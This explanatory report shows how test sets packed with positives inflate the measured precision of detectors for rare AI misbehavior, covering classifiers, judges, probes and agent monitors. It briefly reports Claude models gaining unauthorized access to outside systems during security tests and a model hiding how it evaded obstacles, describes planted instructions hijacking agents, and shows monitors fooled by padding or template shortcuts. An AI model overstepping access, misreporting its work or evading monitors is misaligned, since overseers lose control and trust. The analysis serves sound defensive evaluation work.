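# How sampling choices inflate the measured accuracy of detectors for rare AI misbehavior

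## What these detectors do and how their test sets are built

Companies that operate large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run automated detectors over what those models write and do. A detector scores each case and flags it if the score is high enough. The flag may block an answer, alert a human reviewer or open an investigation. Detectors look for rare misbehavior, such as a user asking for help with a weapon or an AI agent breaking into a system it should leave alone. To have enough bad cases to measure, developers add many bad examples to their test sets, often until these make up half of the set. Accuracy figures from such a set can greatly overstate how well the detector performs in daily use. Part of the gap follows arithmetically from the larger share of bad examples, and part arises because the cases people write or pick for a test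 differ from those that occur in actual use.

### What detectors flag

The oldest common design is the text classifier, a model trained to sort text into harmful and harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic built to stop its model Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It judges each answer together with the question. Attackers had got past an earlier system that judged the two separately, for instance by making the model write "food flavorings" instead of the names of chemicals.

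A language-model judge needs no special training. The developer shows a general-purpose model a conversation and asks whether the conversation breaks the rules. Anthropic now has Claude check its own conversations for violations of the company's usage policy. After each response, a short added instruction prompts Claude to name the kind of harm, if any, and assign a priority for human review. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and flagged 1% of the rest. Because the comparison was with another detector, the 78% measures agreement with that detector and only indirectly the share of real violations caught.

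An activation probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. Since the model computes these anyway, running a probe takes almost no extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) explains how Google DeepMind trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. The company has since deployed such probes. Researchers also use probes to look for deception, which may not be detectable from the text alone. A case study in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a probe to classify whether a model's reply to a question is a lie.

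The last design monitors agents, which are language models that act through tools such as e-mail, file systems and web browsers. An attacker can hijack an agent's session by planting instructions in a web page or message that the agent will read. AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, gives a language model the original request and a record of the agent's actions, and asks it whether the newest step serves some purpose other than the user's. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested it alongside their own detectors in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. Companies also combine designs. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for its internal agents with activation probes at the bottom, a model-based reviewer above them and an investigative agent at the top.

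### Scores, thresholds and the outcome table

All of these detectors assign each case *x* a score *f*(*x*) and flag the case when *f*(*x*) ≥ θ, where θ is a threshold. A case is a positive if it actually contains the misbehavior and a negative otherwise. Each case therefore falls into one of four categories, depending on whether it is positive or negative and whether the detector flags it.

This report's running example is a detector that developers have tested on 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives. It flags 900 of the positives and 10 of the negatives.

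| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 900 true positives (TP) | 100 false negatives (FN) | 1,000 |
| Negative | 10 false positives (FP) | 990 true negatives (TN) | 1,000 |
| Total | 910 | 1,090 | 2,000 |

The usual measures all come from these four numbers.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of positives that the detector flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% |
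| False-positive rate | Share of negatives that the detector flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 1% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are truly positive | TP / (TP + FP) | 98.9% |
| Accuracy | Share of all cases that the detector gets right | (TP + TN) / all cases | 94.5% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 94.2% |

Recall uses only the top row of the outcome table, and the false-positive rate uses only the middle row, so neither depends on the ratio of positives to negatives. The other three measures combine rows, so they can change with that ratio. Precision is 98.9% when half the cases in the test set are positive, but it falls steeply when positives become rare.

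Another measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting as half. If three positives score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two negatives score 0.5 and 0.1, the positive scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A detector that scores at random gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The running example gives only one point on this curve. Recall can only rise or stay level as the threshold drops, so the example's AUROC could be anywhere from 0.891 to 0.999.

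Developers weigh false alarms against missed attacks when they set a detector's threshold, and they do so in different ways. In most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues set it on negatives, so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the chats in WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Abbasi and colleagues set it on positives, flagging 80% of the hijacked sessions in the training data. Kramár and colleagues minimized a weighted average of error rates, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as missed attacks and 25 times as much as false alarms on harmless security questions. A company may also deliberately accept more false alarms for a wider safety margin, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 acknowledges that the model's cybersecurity classifiers will continue to block some harmless uses for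 this reason. Two detectors may therefore differ in recall only because their developers chose different thresholds.

### Why developers add positives

The deployment base rate, written π, is the share of cases in real use that are positive. For serious misbehavior it can be tiny. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that the model was dishonest about evading an obstacle, or tried to hide having done so, in fewer than 0.0002% of completions (one in 500,000). That figure comes from an automated pipeline, so it excludes any cases the pipeline missed.

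The base rate also depends on which transcripts are counted. After Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests, Anthropic searched its records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a first scan found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, all from security tests in which the model might have had internet access. After a fourth incident came to light, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds. A first pass selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The rate was about one incident per 47,000 transcripts in the first search and one per 120 million in the second.

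Random sampling is impractical for measuring recall at rates this low. Suppose one output in 10,000 is positive and a developer draws 10,000 at random. The sample will contain one positive on average, and it has a 37% chance of containing none. With a single positive, the measured recall can only be 0% or 100%. To collect 1,000 positives, the developer would need to have about ten million outputs labeled, which at one minute each would take more than 80 years of full-time work.

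So developers gather positives separately and add as many as they can, which makes the estimate of recall more precise. If a detector catches nine positives out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. If it catches 900 out of 1,000, the interval shrinks to between 88% and 92%. Econometricians, who worked out much of the theory, call a sample "choice-based" when the researcher draws positives and negatives separately and so sets the share of each. Epidemiologists call it a case-control sample.

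The test share, written *s*, is the share of positives in a test or training set. It is 0.5 in the running example, and published tests of AI detectors stay fairly close to that. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or malfunctioning agents and found that positives made up between 16% and 86% of the test sets that mixed both classes. None of the eleven varied the share to measure its effect. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on as few as one positive and up to 1,750 negatives, but they used a 50/50 test set even though they were studying scarce positives. This did not distort their results, because they reported only AUROC and recall at a 1% false-positive rate, which, unlike precision and F1, do not depend on the test share.

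### Where the cases come from

Many positives come from red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Cunningham and colleagues used a test set of about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers sought weapons-related information. They excluded anyone whose exchanges had been used to train the classifier, and used language models to grade whether each answer was harmful. Kramár and colleagues had security experts write and label short attack requests, then made variants of them. They applied known jailbreaks (text manipulations that get a model past its safeguards), inserted other requests into up to a million tokens of computer code, and asked Gemini to retell attacks as stories. Retelling can make an attack harmless, so they added an automatic check that the model's response was still harmful.

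Researchers usually produce examples of deception by instructing a model to deceive. In the data for the lie-detection study in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, a user asks whether a statement is true, and a hidden instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. Other datasets put pressure on the model without explicitly asking it to lie, for example by having the user say that their boss insists on a wrong date for the Eiffel Tower. Some researchers train a model to misbehave, which gives them a steady supply of examples whose cause they know.

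Synthetic data fills most of the remaining gaps. AgentDrift, one of the two collections of agent sessions that Abbasi and colleagues used, consists of 12,536 sessions, all written by a language model. OpenAI and Anthropic check the monitors of their internal agents with transcripts constructed to contain an attack. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that such checks are informative only if the constructed attacks resemble real ones. Real ones are hard to find. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a language-model judge searched those chats and marked 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clear misuse.

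Negatives are plentiful, but choosing among them is difficult. Developers can take ordinary traffic, stripped of personal details, or a public collection such as WildChat. Ordinary traffic is unlabeled, but it can still be used to bound the false-positive rate. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their finished system on a month of real queries, it flagged 0.05% of them. That figure includes both true and false alarms, so if nearly all the traffic is harmless, the false-positive rate on it cannot be much above 0.05%.

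Other negatives, called hard negatives, are harmless cases that look like positives. Kramár and colleagues included questions about how a famous data breach worked, and long conversations that resemble a slow build-up to an attack but never turn malicious. A matched sample goes further by pairing each positive with a negative that resembles it in chosen respects. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a study of deception probes, uses an extreme form of matching in its training data. In one pair, the same statement about the blue whale follows both a prompt asking the model to pretend to be an honest person and a prompt asking it to pretend to be a deceptive one.

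Anyone who builds a test set this way chooses how many positives to include, which positives to use, and which negatives to set beside them. The ratio of positives to negatives directly affects precision, accuracy and F1, while the choice of negatives affects the false-positive rate and the choice of positives affects recall. Many corrections adjust only for the share of positives. They assume a pure base-rate shift, meaning that test and deployment differ only in that share and the cases within each class are alike in both. If so, recall and the false-positive rate are the same in deployment as in the test, and a short formula gives the precision at any base rate. This is a strong assumption when the positives are hand-written attacks and the negatives come from a public chat collection.

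### What counts as one case

Every rate so far has been a share of cases, and a case may be a message, a session or a user. In the lie-detection study, a case is one question and its reply. Zhang and colleagues use conversations as cases, and Abbasi and colleagues use whole agent sessions. The choice of unit changes both the base rate and the error rates.

Suppose one message in 10,000 is positive and every session has 20 messages. If each positive message is in a different session, about one session in 500 contains one. If instead every message in a bad session is positive, the base rate per session is still one in 10,000. Suppose also that the detector has a false-positive rate of 1% per message and flags a session whenever it flags any message in it. If its errors are independent, it will flag 18% of harmless sessions (1 − 0.99²⁰). Recall per session also rises when bad sessions contain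 several positive messages. In practice, errors are seldom independent. A programmer who writes security code all day may trigger the same false alarm repeatedly, while most people never trigger it. The share of harmless sessions flagged is then below 18%, though usually still well above 1%.

Several current detectors have this structure. AlignmentCheck examines an agent's actions one at a time and flags the session if any of them looks wrong. The probe of Cunningham and colleagues scores each token (a word or part of a word) in an answer, although the labels apply to the whole exchange. To prevent a single high-scoring token from getting a harmless answer flagged, they average the scores over 16 tokens during training and use a running average in operation. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which re-tests detectors of planted instructions, reports both the share of harmless tool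 outputs that a detector flags and the share of tasks with at least one such false alarm. The per-task rate is the one that matters to someone whose agent halts at every alarm.

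## How a raised share of positives inflates precision

Suppose a company runs the detector from our running example on a million cases, of which about 1,000, or one in 1,000, are positive. The detector flags 900 of the positives and 1% of the 999,000 negatives, or 9,990. Reviewers therefore receive 10,890 flags, of which 8.3% are correct, compared with 98.9% in the test. The detector's error rates are the same as before, but the test had one negative for every positive and real use has 999, so there are 999 times as many false alarms for each true one.

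This calculation assumes a pure base-rate shift. That assumption often fails, but it isolates the part of the gap that comes from arithmetic alone.

### From recall and false-positive rate to precision

Bayes' rule gives precision directly. Writing FPR for the false-positive rate, a share recall × π of all cases is positive and flagged, and a share FPR × (1 − π) is negative and flagged. Hence:

precision = recall × π / (recall × π + FPR × (1 − π))

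The formula becomes simpler with odds, the ratio of a probability to its complement (a probability of 75% means odds of 3). The share of flags that are false, 1 − precision, has the same denominator as precision, so the denominator cancels when one is divided by the other:

precision / (1 − precision) = (recall / FPR) × π / (1 − π)

The ratio recall / FPR is how many times more likely the detector is to flag a positive than a negative. It depends only on the detector and its threshold, and it is 90 in the running example.

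| Deployment base rate | False alarms per true positive | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01 | 98.9% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 90.9% |
| 1% | 1.1 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 11.1 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 111.1 | 0.9% |

As the base rate falls from 50% to 10%, precision drops by only eight percentage points, although the ratio of true to false positives drops from 90 to 10. Precision reaches 50% at a base rate of FPR / (recall + FPR), which is about 1.1% here. Far below that point, precision is almost proportional to the base rate.

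Many publications give precision but no false-positive rate. A reader who knows the test share *s* can still convert the figure, because recall / FPR is the same on both sides and drops out:

deployment odds of precision = test odds of precision × [π / (1 − π)] / [*s* / (1 − *s*)]

A published precision of 95% means 19 true positives for every false positive, or odds of 19. Moving from a test set with 30% positives to a base rate of 0.1% multiplies those odds by 0.00100 / 0.429, or 0.0023, which leaves odds of 0.044 and a precision of 4.2%. The multiplier is the same for every detector tested on that set. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of planted instructions, reports that one fine-tuned model has a precision of 89.3% when one input in ten is an attack, 43.1% at one in 100 and 7.0% at one in 1,000.

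The conversion magnifies small errors in a high test precision. A precision reported as 99% could be anything from 98.5% to 99.5% before rounding, which corresponds to odds of 66 to 199. If the test set was balanced, precision at a base rate of 0.1% is between 6% and 17%. A test precision of 100% is even less informative, since it converts to 100% at every base rate. It may only mean that the test had too few negatives to produce a false alarm. When a detector flags none of 1,000 negatives, the 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate is about 0.3%. At that false-positive rate and 90% recall, its precision at a base rate of 0.1% would be as low as 23%.

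### False alarms as the limiting factor

Solving the odds formula for the false-positive rate shows how low it must be to reach a target precision:

required FPR = recall × [π / (1 − π)] × (1 − target) / target

At a base rate of 0.1% and 90% recall, a detector needs a false-positive rate of about 0.09% to reach 50% precision, one eleventh of the rate in the running example. To reach 90% precision, it needs a rate of 0.01%. Better recall cannot make up the difference, because raising it from 90% to 100% multiplies the odds that a flagged case is a true positive by only 1.11. The false-positive rate can in principle fall by a factor of ten or a hundred, which would multiply those odds by the same factor.

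The same problem arises in detecting computer intrusions. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and has two break-ins, each affecting about ten records. The base rate is then two in 100,000. A detector that catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000 has a precision of 66%. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, precision is still 58%. But if the false-positive rate rises to one in 1,000, precision drops to about 2%, even with perfect recall. Because Axelsson treats ten records as one event, the higher rate produces about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones.

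He then looked at published tests of intrusion detectors. Several had false-positive rates ten to 1,000 times as high as the one in 100,000 needed in his scenario. At those rates, between one in ten and one in 1,000 alarms would have been real. A few detectors came close to the needed rate, including the best system in a large evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency.

Axelsson acknowledged that two of his inputs were guesses. He assumed the base rate because figures on real intrusion attempts were hard to get. He also believed that staff would stop trusting a system if half of its alarms were false, but he based this on studies of operators of power stations, paper mills and ships. How much precision is enough depends on what happens after a flag. A reviewer who needs two minutes per flag might accept a precision of 8% if a missed case could be a weapons attack. If each flag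 blocked a user's account, the same precision would mean eleven wrongly blocked users for every real offender. Axelsson's more lasting point is that developers should measure false alarms against the number of intrusions they expect, not the number of harmless events.

### Which measures move with the base rate

Under a pure base-rate shift, recall, the false-positive rate and AUROC all stay the same. Precision changes, and so does F1, because it contains precision. At a given base rate:

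F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall + FPR × (1 − π) / π)

Accuracy also depends on the share of positives, π, but it can move in the opposite direction from precision. It is the weighted average of recall, with weight π, and the share of negatives that the detector correctly leaves unflagged, with weight 1 − π. As positives become rarer, the running example's accuracy rises towards 99% while its precision falls towards zero.

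| Deployment base rate | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy of a detector that never flags anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.2% | 94.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 98.1% | 90% |
| 1% | 62.3% | 98.9% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 15.1% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1.8% | 99.0% | 99.99% |

At a base rate of 1%, the detector would be slightly more accurate if it flagged nothing. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) lists accuracy among the measures that stay the same between a balanced and an imbalanced test set. Accuracy stays the same there only because the example classifier gets 60% of positives and 60% of negatives right, so its accuracy is 60% whatever the share of positives.

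The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) also depends on the base rate. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold drops. One common way to compute the area, called average precision, averages the precision at each positive's score. Saito and Rehmsmeier note that a detector that scores at random has an AUPRC equal to the share of positives. That is 0.5 on a balanced set and 0.001 when one case in 1,000 is positive, so an AUPRC of 0.4 is worse than random on the first set but may be excellent on the second.

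A change in the base rate can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. For example, detector A might have high recall and a moderate false-positive rate, while detector B misses more positives but rarely raises a false alarm.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 2% | 0.1% |
| F1 on a balanced test set | 96.4% | 82.3% |
| F1 at a 0.1% base rate | 8.7% | 51.9% |
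| Precision at a 0.1% base rate | 4.5% | 41% |
| Positives caught per million cases | 950 | 700 |
| False alarms per million cases | 19,980 | 999 |

(The last two rows also assume a base rate of 0.1%.)

On a balanced leaderboard, A would have a much higher F1 score than B. The two scores are equal at a base rate of about 5%, and B's is higher below that. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) demonstrate such reversals for both F1 and AUPRC in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*. They warn that researchers could pick the share of positives at which their own method looks best, and they suggest plotting these measures against the base rate instead of reporting a single value.

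A company can't choose between the detectors on F1 alone. Per million cases, A catches 250 more positives than B and raises 18,981 more false alarms, about 76 for each extra catch. That might be acceptable if an inexpensive second-stage check handles the flagged cases, but too many for human reviewers. The table also doesn't show whether A, at a higher threshold, could match B's false-positive rate and still catch more positives, which is one reason to publish the whole curve.

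### Recomputing a test at a chosen base rate

Brabec and colleagues advise against discarding test cases to make the share of positives match real use. They used an image classifier to find pictures of one kind of lizard, which made up one in 1,000 images of a standard test set, and wanted its precision-recall curve for a share of one in 100. They could apply the formula to all the images or randomly discard about nine tenths of the negatives. When they discarded negatives, in 30 separate draws, the curves differed considerably even though each used 5,000 images. Abbasi and colleagues found that discarding positives made the confidence interval for one detector's result at a 2% attack rate 2.46 times as wide as reweighting did.

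Even when an evaluation keeps every case, most of the uncertainty in precision can come from the false-positive rate. The 1% rate in the running example is based on ten false alarms among 1,000 negatives, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. At a base rate of 0.1%, precision could then be anywhere from 5% to 16%, before allowing for any error in recall.

Brabec and colleagues prove that if recall and the false-positive rate both lie within their margins of error, the resulting range of precision, at any base rate, is never wider than the larger of the two relative margins (each margin divided by its estimate). With recall of 60% ± 6 points and a false-positive rate of 0.1% ± 0.01 points, both relative margins are 10%, so the range is at most ten percentage points wide. If the margin on the false-positive rate is 0.05 points instead, the range can reach 31 points. A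 good test set therefore doesn't need a realistic ratio between the classes, but it does need enough cases of each to estimate both rates precisely, which takes a great many negatives when the false-positive rate is very low.

Siblini and colleagues at the payments company Worldline extended the conversion from a single threshold to the whole precision-recall curve. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini, Fréry and colleagues, 2019) multiplies the count of false positives at each threshold by

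*w* = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] / [π / (1 − π)]

so that each test negative counts for as many negatives as it stands for in use. Precision becomes TP / (TP + *w* × FP). Averaging these corrected values over the positives gives calibrated average precision.

In the earlier example, the three positives score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and the two negatives score 0.5 and 0.1. Precision at the three positives is 1, 1 and 3/4, so ordinary average precision is 0.92. For a base rate of 1%, each negative gets a weight of 1.5 × 99 = 148.5. Precision at the third positive then falls to 3 / (3 + 148.5), or 0.02, and calibrated average precision is 0.67. The AUROC stays at 5/6. Precision at the two highest positives stays at 1 only because neither negative happened to score above them, so calibrated average precision needs many negatives, just as the simple conversion does.

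Siblini and colleagues checked the correction on a million synthetic points. As they lowered the share of positives from 50% to 0.1%, ordinary AUPRC and F1 fell sharply, while the calibrated versions barely moved. On credit-card data with 0.17% fraud, calibrated AUPRC closely matched the average over 1,000 random subsamples. The choice of reference base rate still matters. On four datasets with under 1% positives, calibrating AUPRC to 50% produced model rankings closer to AUROC's than to ordinary AUPRC's. For a model about to be deployed, they recommend using the lowest base rate the developer expects, which gives the worst case. In research on language models, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses a calibrated F1 and derives that it doesn't depend on the share of positives in the test set.

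Calibrating AUPRC to a different base rate requires the classifier's scores, or at least its full curve. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (2024), Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues tried to correct AUPRC alone by subtracting the random baseline, dividing by it, and rescaling. None of these corrections worked, because the effect of the base rate depends on the shape of each classifier's curve. A reader therefore can't convert a published AUPRC to a different base rate the way they can convert a published precision.

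### The dispute over AUROC

The share of positives in a test set does not affect AUROC, so AUROC may look like the ideal headline figure when that share is artificial. Many studies of AI detectors lead with it. Anthropic, for instance, reported AUROC scores above 99% for probes that detect when a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave on a hidden trigger, is about to misbehave.

AUROC averages recall over every false-positive rate from 0% to 100%, but when positives are rare, only very low false-positive rates are usable. A detector that scores 95% of positives above every negative and the remaining 5% below every negative has an AUROC of 0.95. So does a detector that scores all positives above 95% of negatives but below the other 5%. The first detector can catch 95% of positives with no false alarms. The second has to flag 5% of all negatives before it catches any positives, so at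 a base rate of 0.1% its precision never exceeds 2%.

Real detectors fall between these extremes. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches 50% of positives at a 1% false-positive rate and 22% at a 0.1% rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports an agent monitor with an AUROC of 0.957 that caught 64% of positives at a threshold meant to hold the false-positive rate to 5%.

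Saito and Rehmsmeier recommended precision-recall plots when positives are rare. Readers can see at once from a precision of 0.33 that a third of the flags are right, but a ROC curve looks the same at every base rate, so they can easily overlook the false alarms. Mihelich, Castagnos and Dognin (2024), in *Interplay of ROC and Precision-Recall AUCs*, derived the highest and lowest AUPRC that a given AUROC allows. They concluded that a good AUROC does not guarantee a high AUPRC on imbalanced data, and that AUPRC should sometimes take priority.

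McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the widespread belief that AUPRC is generally better than AUROC when positives are rare. They show that AUROC equals one minus the average false-positive rate across thresholds set at each positive's score. The formula for AUPRC is the same, except that it divides each false-positive rate by the share of all cases flagged at that threshold and multiplies the average by the share of negatives. High thresholds flag few cases, so AUPRC gives the most weight to errors among the highest scores.

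Correcting an error near the top of a ranking raises average precision more than correcting one near the bottom, while AUROC rises equally in both cases. Suppose four cases, ranked from highest score to lowest, are negative, positive, negative, positive. The AUROC is 0.25 and the average precision is 0.5. Swapping either the top two or the bottom two raises AUROC to 0.5, but average precision rises to 0.75 with the top swap and only 0.58 with the bottom one. McDermott and colleagues therefore base the choice of metric on which errors matter to the user, not on how rare positives are. They recommend AUROC for comparing models without a specific use in mind and for screening tasks in which a miss is very harmful. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are much more harmful than misses and fairness between groups is not a concern.

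The condition about fairness comes from another result. When one group has far more positives than another, the correction that raises AUPRC most tends to be in that group. In a simulation with base rates of 5% and 1%, choosing models by AUPRC mainly helped the 5% group, and in one version it made the detector worse for the 1% group. The evidence from real datasets was mixed where the groups' base rates were close and stronger where they were further apart. A company that tunes one detector for several products could have the same problem, with most of the improvement going to the product where violations are most common.

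McDermott and colleagues also searched for the origin of the belief. They found 424 papers that repeat it. Of these, 167 cite no source, and another 135 cite only works that don't contain the claim.

Richardson and colleagues defend AUROC on simpler grounds. In their simulations, AUROC stayed constant as the ratio of positives to negatives went from 1:1 to 1:99, while AUPRC changed drastically. At one point on the curve, precision was 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99, about what the odds formula predicts. They don't see the lower precision as a hidden failure, because the classifier is the same and only the dataset differs. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) likewise finds "no grounds to call AUROC misleading", since AUPRC is lower only because it measures something else.

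These objections are a good reason not to choose AUPRC automatically whenever positives are rare, but they do not make AUROC a good headline figure for a detector in use. McDermott and colleagues set aside the complaint that AUROC looks misleadingly high because they treat it as a matter of communication, separate from comparing models. But a headline figure is a form of communication, so the complaint still applies to it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) keeps the two purposes apart. It uses AUROC to measure how well a model's activations separate lies from truthful statements, and acknowledges that a working lie detector would need strict limits on false positives.

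For deployment, recall at a stated low false-positive rate is more useful than the area under either curve, because it can be converted directly into precision at any base rate. Richardson and colleagues suggest computing AUROC only up to a false-positive rate of 10%, but that limit is far too loose for most AI monitoring. At a base rate of 0.1%, a detector with a 10% false-positive rate has a precision of at most 1%. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports recall at a 1% false-positive rate alongside AUROC, and leaves the recall entry blank for test sets with fewer than 100 negatives, where a single false alarm puts the rate above 1%. Even a precision of one half at a base rate of 0.1% requires a false-positive rate of 0.09%, and measuring a rate that low takes much larger test sets. A developer would need about 11,000 negatives to see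 ten false alarms at that rate.

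## What happens to AI detectors when their tests are re-scored at low base rates

In 2026 several research groups calculated the precision of AI detectors at base rates between 0.1% and 10%. They measured recall and the false-positive rate on an ordinary test set, assumed a base rate, and computed precision with Bayes' rule. At a base rate of 1% or 2%, most of the detectors that had done well on a test set with many positives would send reviewers mainly false alarms. No group observed this in deployment, and the calculations hold only if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same when the base rate changes. Some of the same studies contain evidence that these rates change outside the test.

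### How researchers evaluate agent monitors now

Few evaluations go this far, and none of the eleven that Abbasi and colleagues audited varied the share of positives. Eight report precision, F1 or both, the measures that depend most on that share. Only four report a measure that covers all thresholds, such as AUROC. Six include no test on data from a second benchmark or source, and the other five include only a partial one. One of those five, for example, used outside data that contained anomalous sessions but no harmless ones, so it could not measure false alarms there. Only one of the eleven evaluations tested its detector against attackers who adapt to it.

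The audit covers detectors that read records of agents' actions, and it may have missed some because it relied on targeted searches. It provides little evidence about practice elsewhere, such as in companies' unpublished tests.

### Hijacked agents at a 2% attack rate

Abbasi and colleagues then re-scored a range of detectors themselves, using two collections of agent sessions. AgentDrift, the collection written entirely by a language model, has a test set of 831 hijacked sessions and 825 negatives, including 225 hard negatives. AgentDojo consists of recorded runs of five commercial models. A planted instruction achieved the attacker's goal in 2,294 of these runs, and 392 are harmless.

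The simplest detectors are logistic regressions, which add up weighted features and convert the sum into a probability. One uses ten features of the agent's behavior, such as session length, and another adds counts of the tools the agent called. A small neural network processes the tool calls in order. A text classifier weighs the words and word pairs in the full record, including the planted instruction. The last detector is AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, which the researchers ran with two language models, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5. AlignmentCheck applies its own decision rule, while the other detectors use thresholds that catch 80% of the hijacked training sessions.

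| Detector, tested on AgentDrift | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision on the test set | Precision at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 74% | 5.4% |
| Behavior and tools | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 80% | 7.6% |
| Sequence of tool calls | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 94% | 23.8% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 79% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 74% | 5.4% |
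| Full text | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% | 100% (at least 77%) |

If 20 of 1,000 sessions are hijacked, the detector that uses behavior and tools raises about 203 alerts, of which 15 are correct. It has an AUROC of 0.879 but raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At a base rate of 0.1%, its precision would be 0.4%. The neural network does better, but three in four of its alerts would still be false, and it misses almost a third of the hijacked sessions.

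The choice of negatives affects precision about as much as the base rate does. The detector that uses behavior and tools flags 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision is 11.7% if all negatives are ordinary and 3.9% if all are hard. The 7.6% in the table is for the test set's own mix, in which 27% of the negatives are hard. Switching from all hard negatives to all ordinary ones raises precision about as much as tripling the base rate would.

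The 2% rate is an assumption. Abbasi and colleagues expect successful hijacks to be a small but unknown share of sessions, and they limited their main results to rates of 1% to 10% because their test sets were too small to support lower ones.

### A near-perfect detector that fails on new data

The text classifier appears to solve the problem. It raised no false alarm on 825 negatives, and even the upper limit on its false-positive rate leaves a precision of 77% at a 2% attack rate. (At 0.1%, the same limit would allow a precision as low as 14%.)

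However, the detector had mostly learned to recognize the templates used to write AgentDrift. The language model that produced the sessions followed a different template for each kind. For example, the token "2026" appears in 74% of the harmless training sessions, 5% of the hijacked ones and none of the hard negatives. Deleting all digits barely changed the AUROC, because many other words also reveal the template. AgentDojo has a similar flaw. Five fixed attack phrases occur in 99.6% of its hijacked sessions and none of the harmless ones, so a search for those phrases would have an AUROC of 0.998.

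Detectors trained on AgentDrift and tested on AgentDojo ranked sessions no better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52. The text classifier flagged no AgentDojo sessions, so its recall fell from 76% to zero. The detector that uses behavior and tools flagged 22.4% of harmless sessions and 22.5% of hijacked ones, which makes its precision practically equal to the base rate. The same types of detector reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so the sessions do contain patterns that detectors can learn. Because the two collections differ in tools, tasks, attacks and labels, the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the failure.

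Error rates also shifted within AgentDrift. The researchers hid more and more tool names at test time to imitate an agent with tools that were absent from the detector's training data. With all names hidden, the false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66% for the detector that uses behavior and tools, and from 4.5% to 74% for the neural network. The network had ranked sessions best when no names were hidden, but it now ranked them worse than both logistic regressions did. Hiding some tool names at random during training largely prevented this, keeping the network's false-positive rate between 5% and 7%.

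The detectors are also vulnerable to padding. Adding 1,200 characters of it to the planted text cut recall from 77% to 3% for the detector that uses behavior and tools, and from 68% to zero for the network. The researchers did not check whether the padded attacks would still fool an agent.

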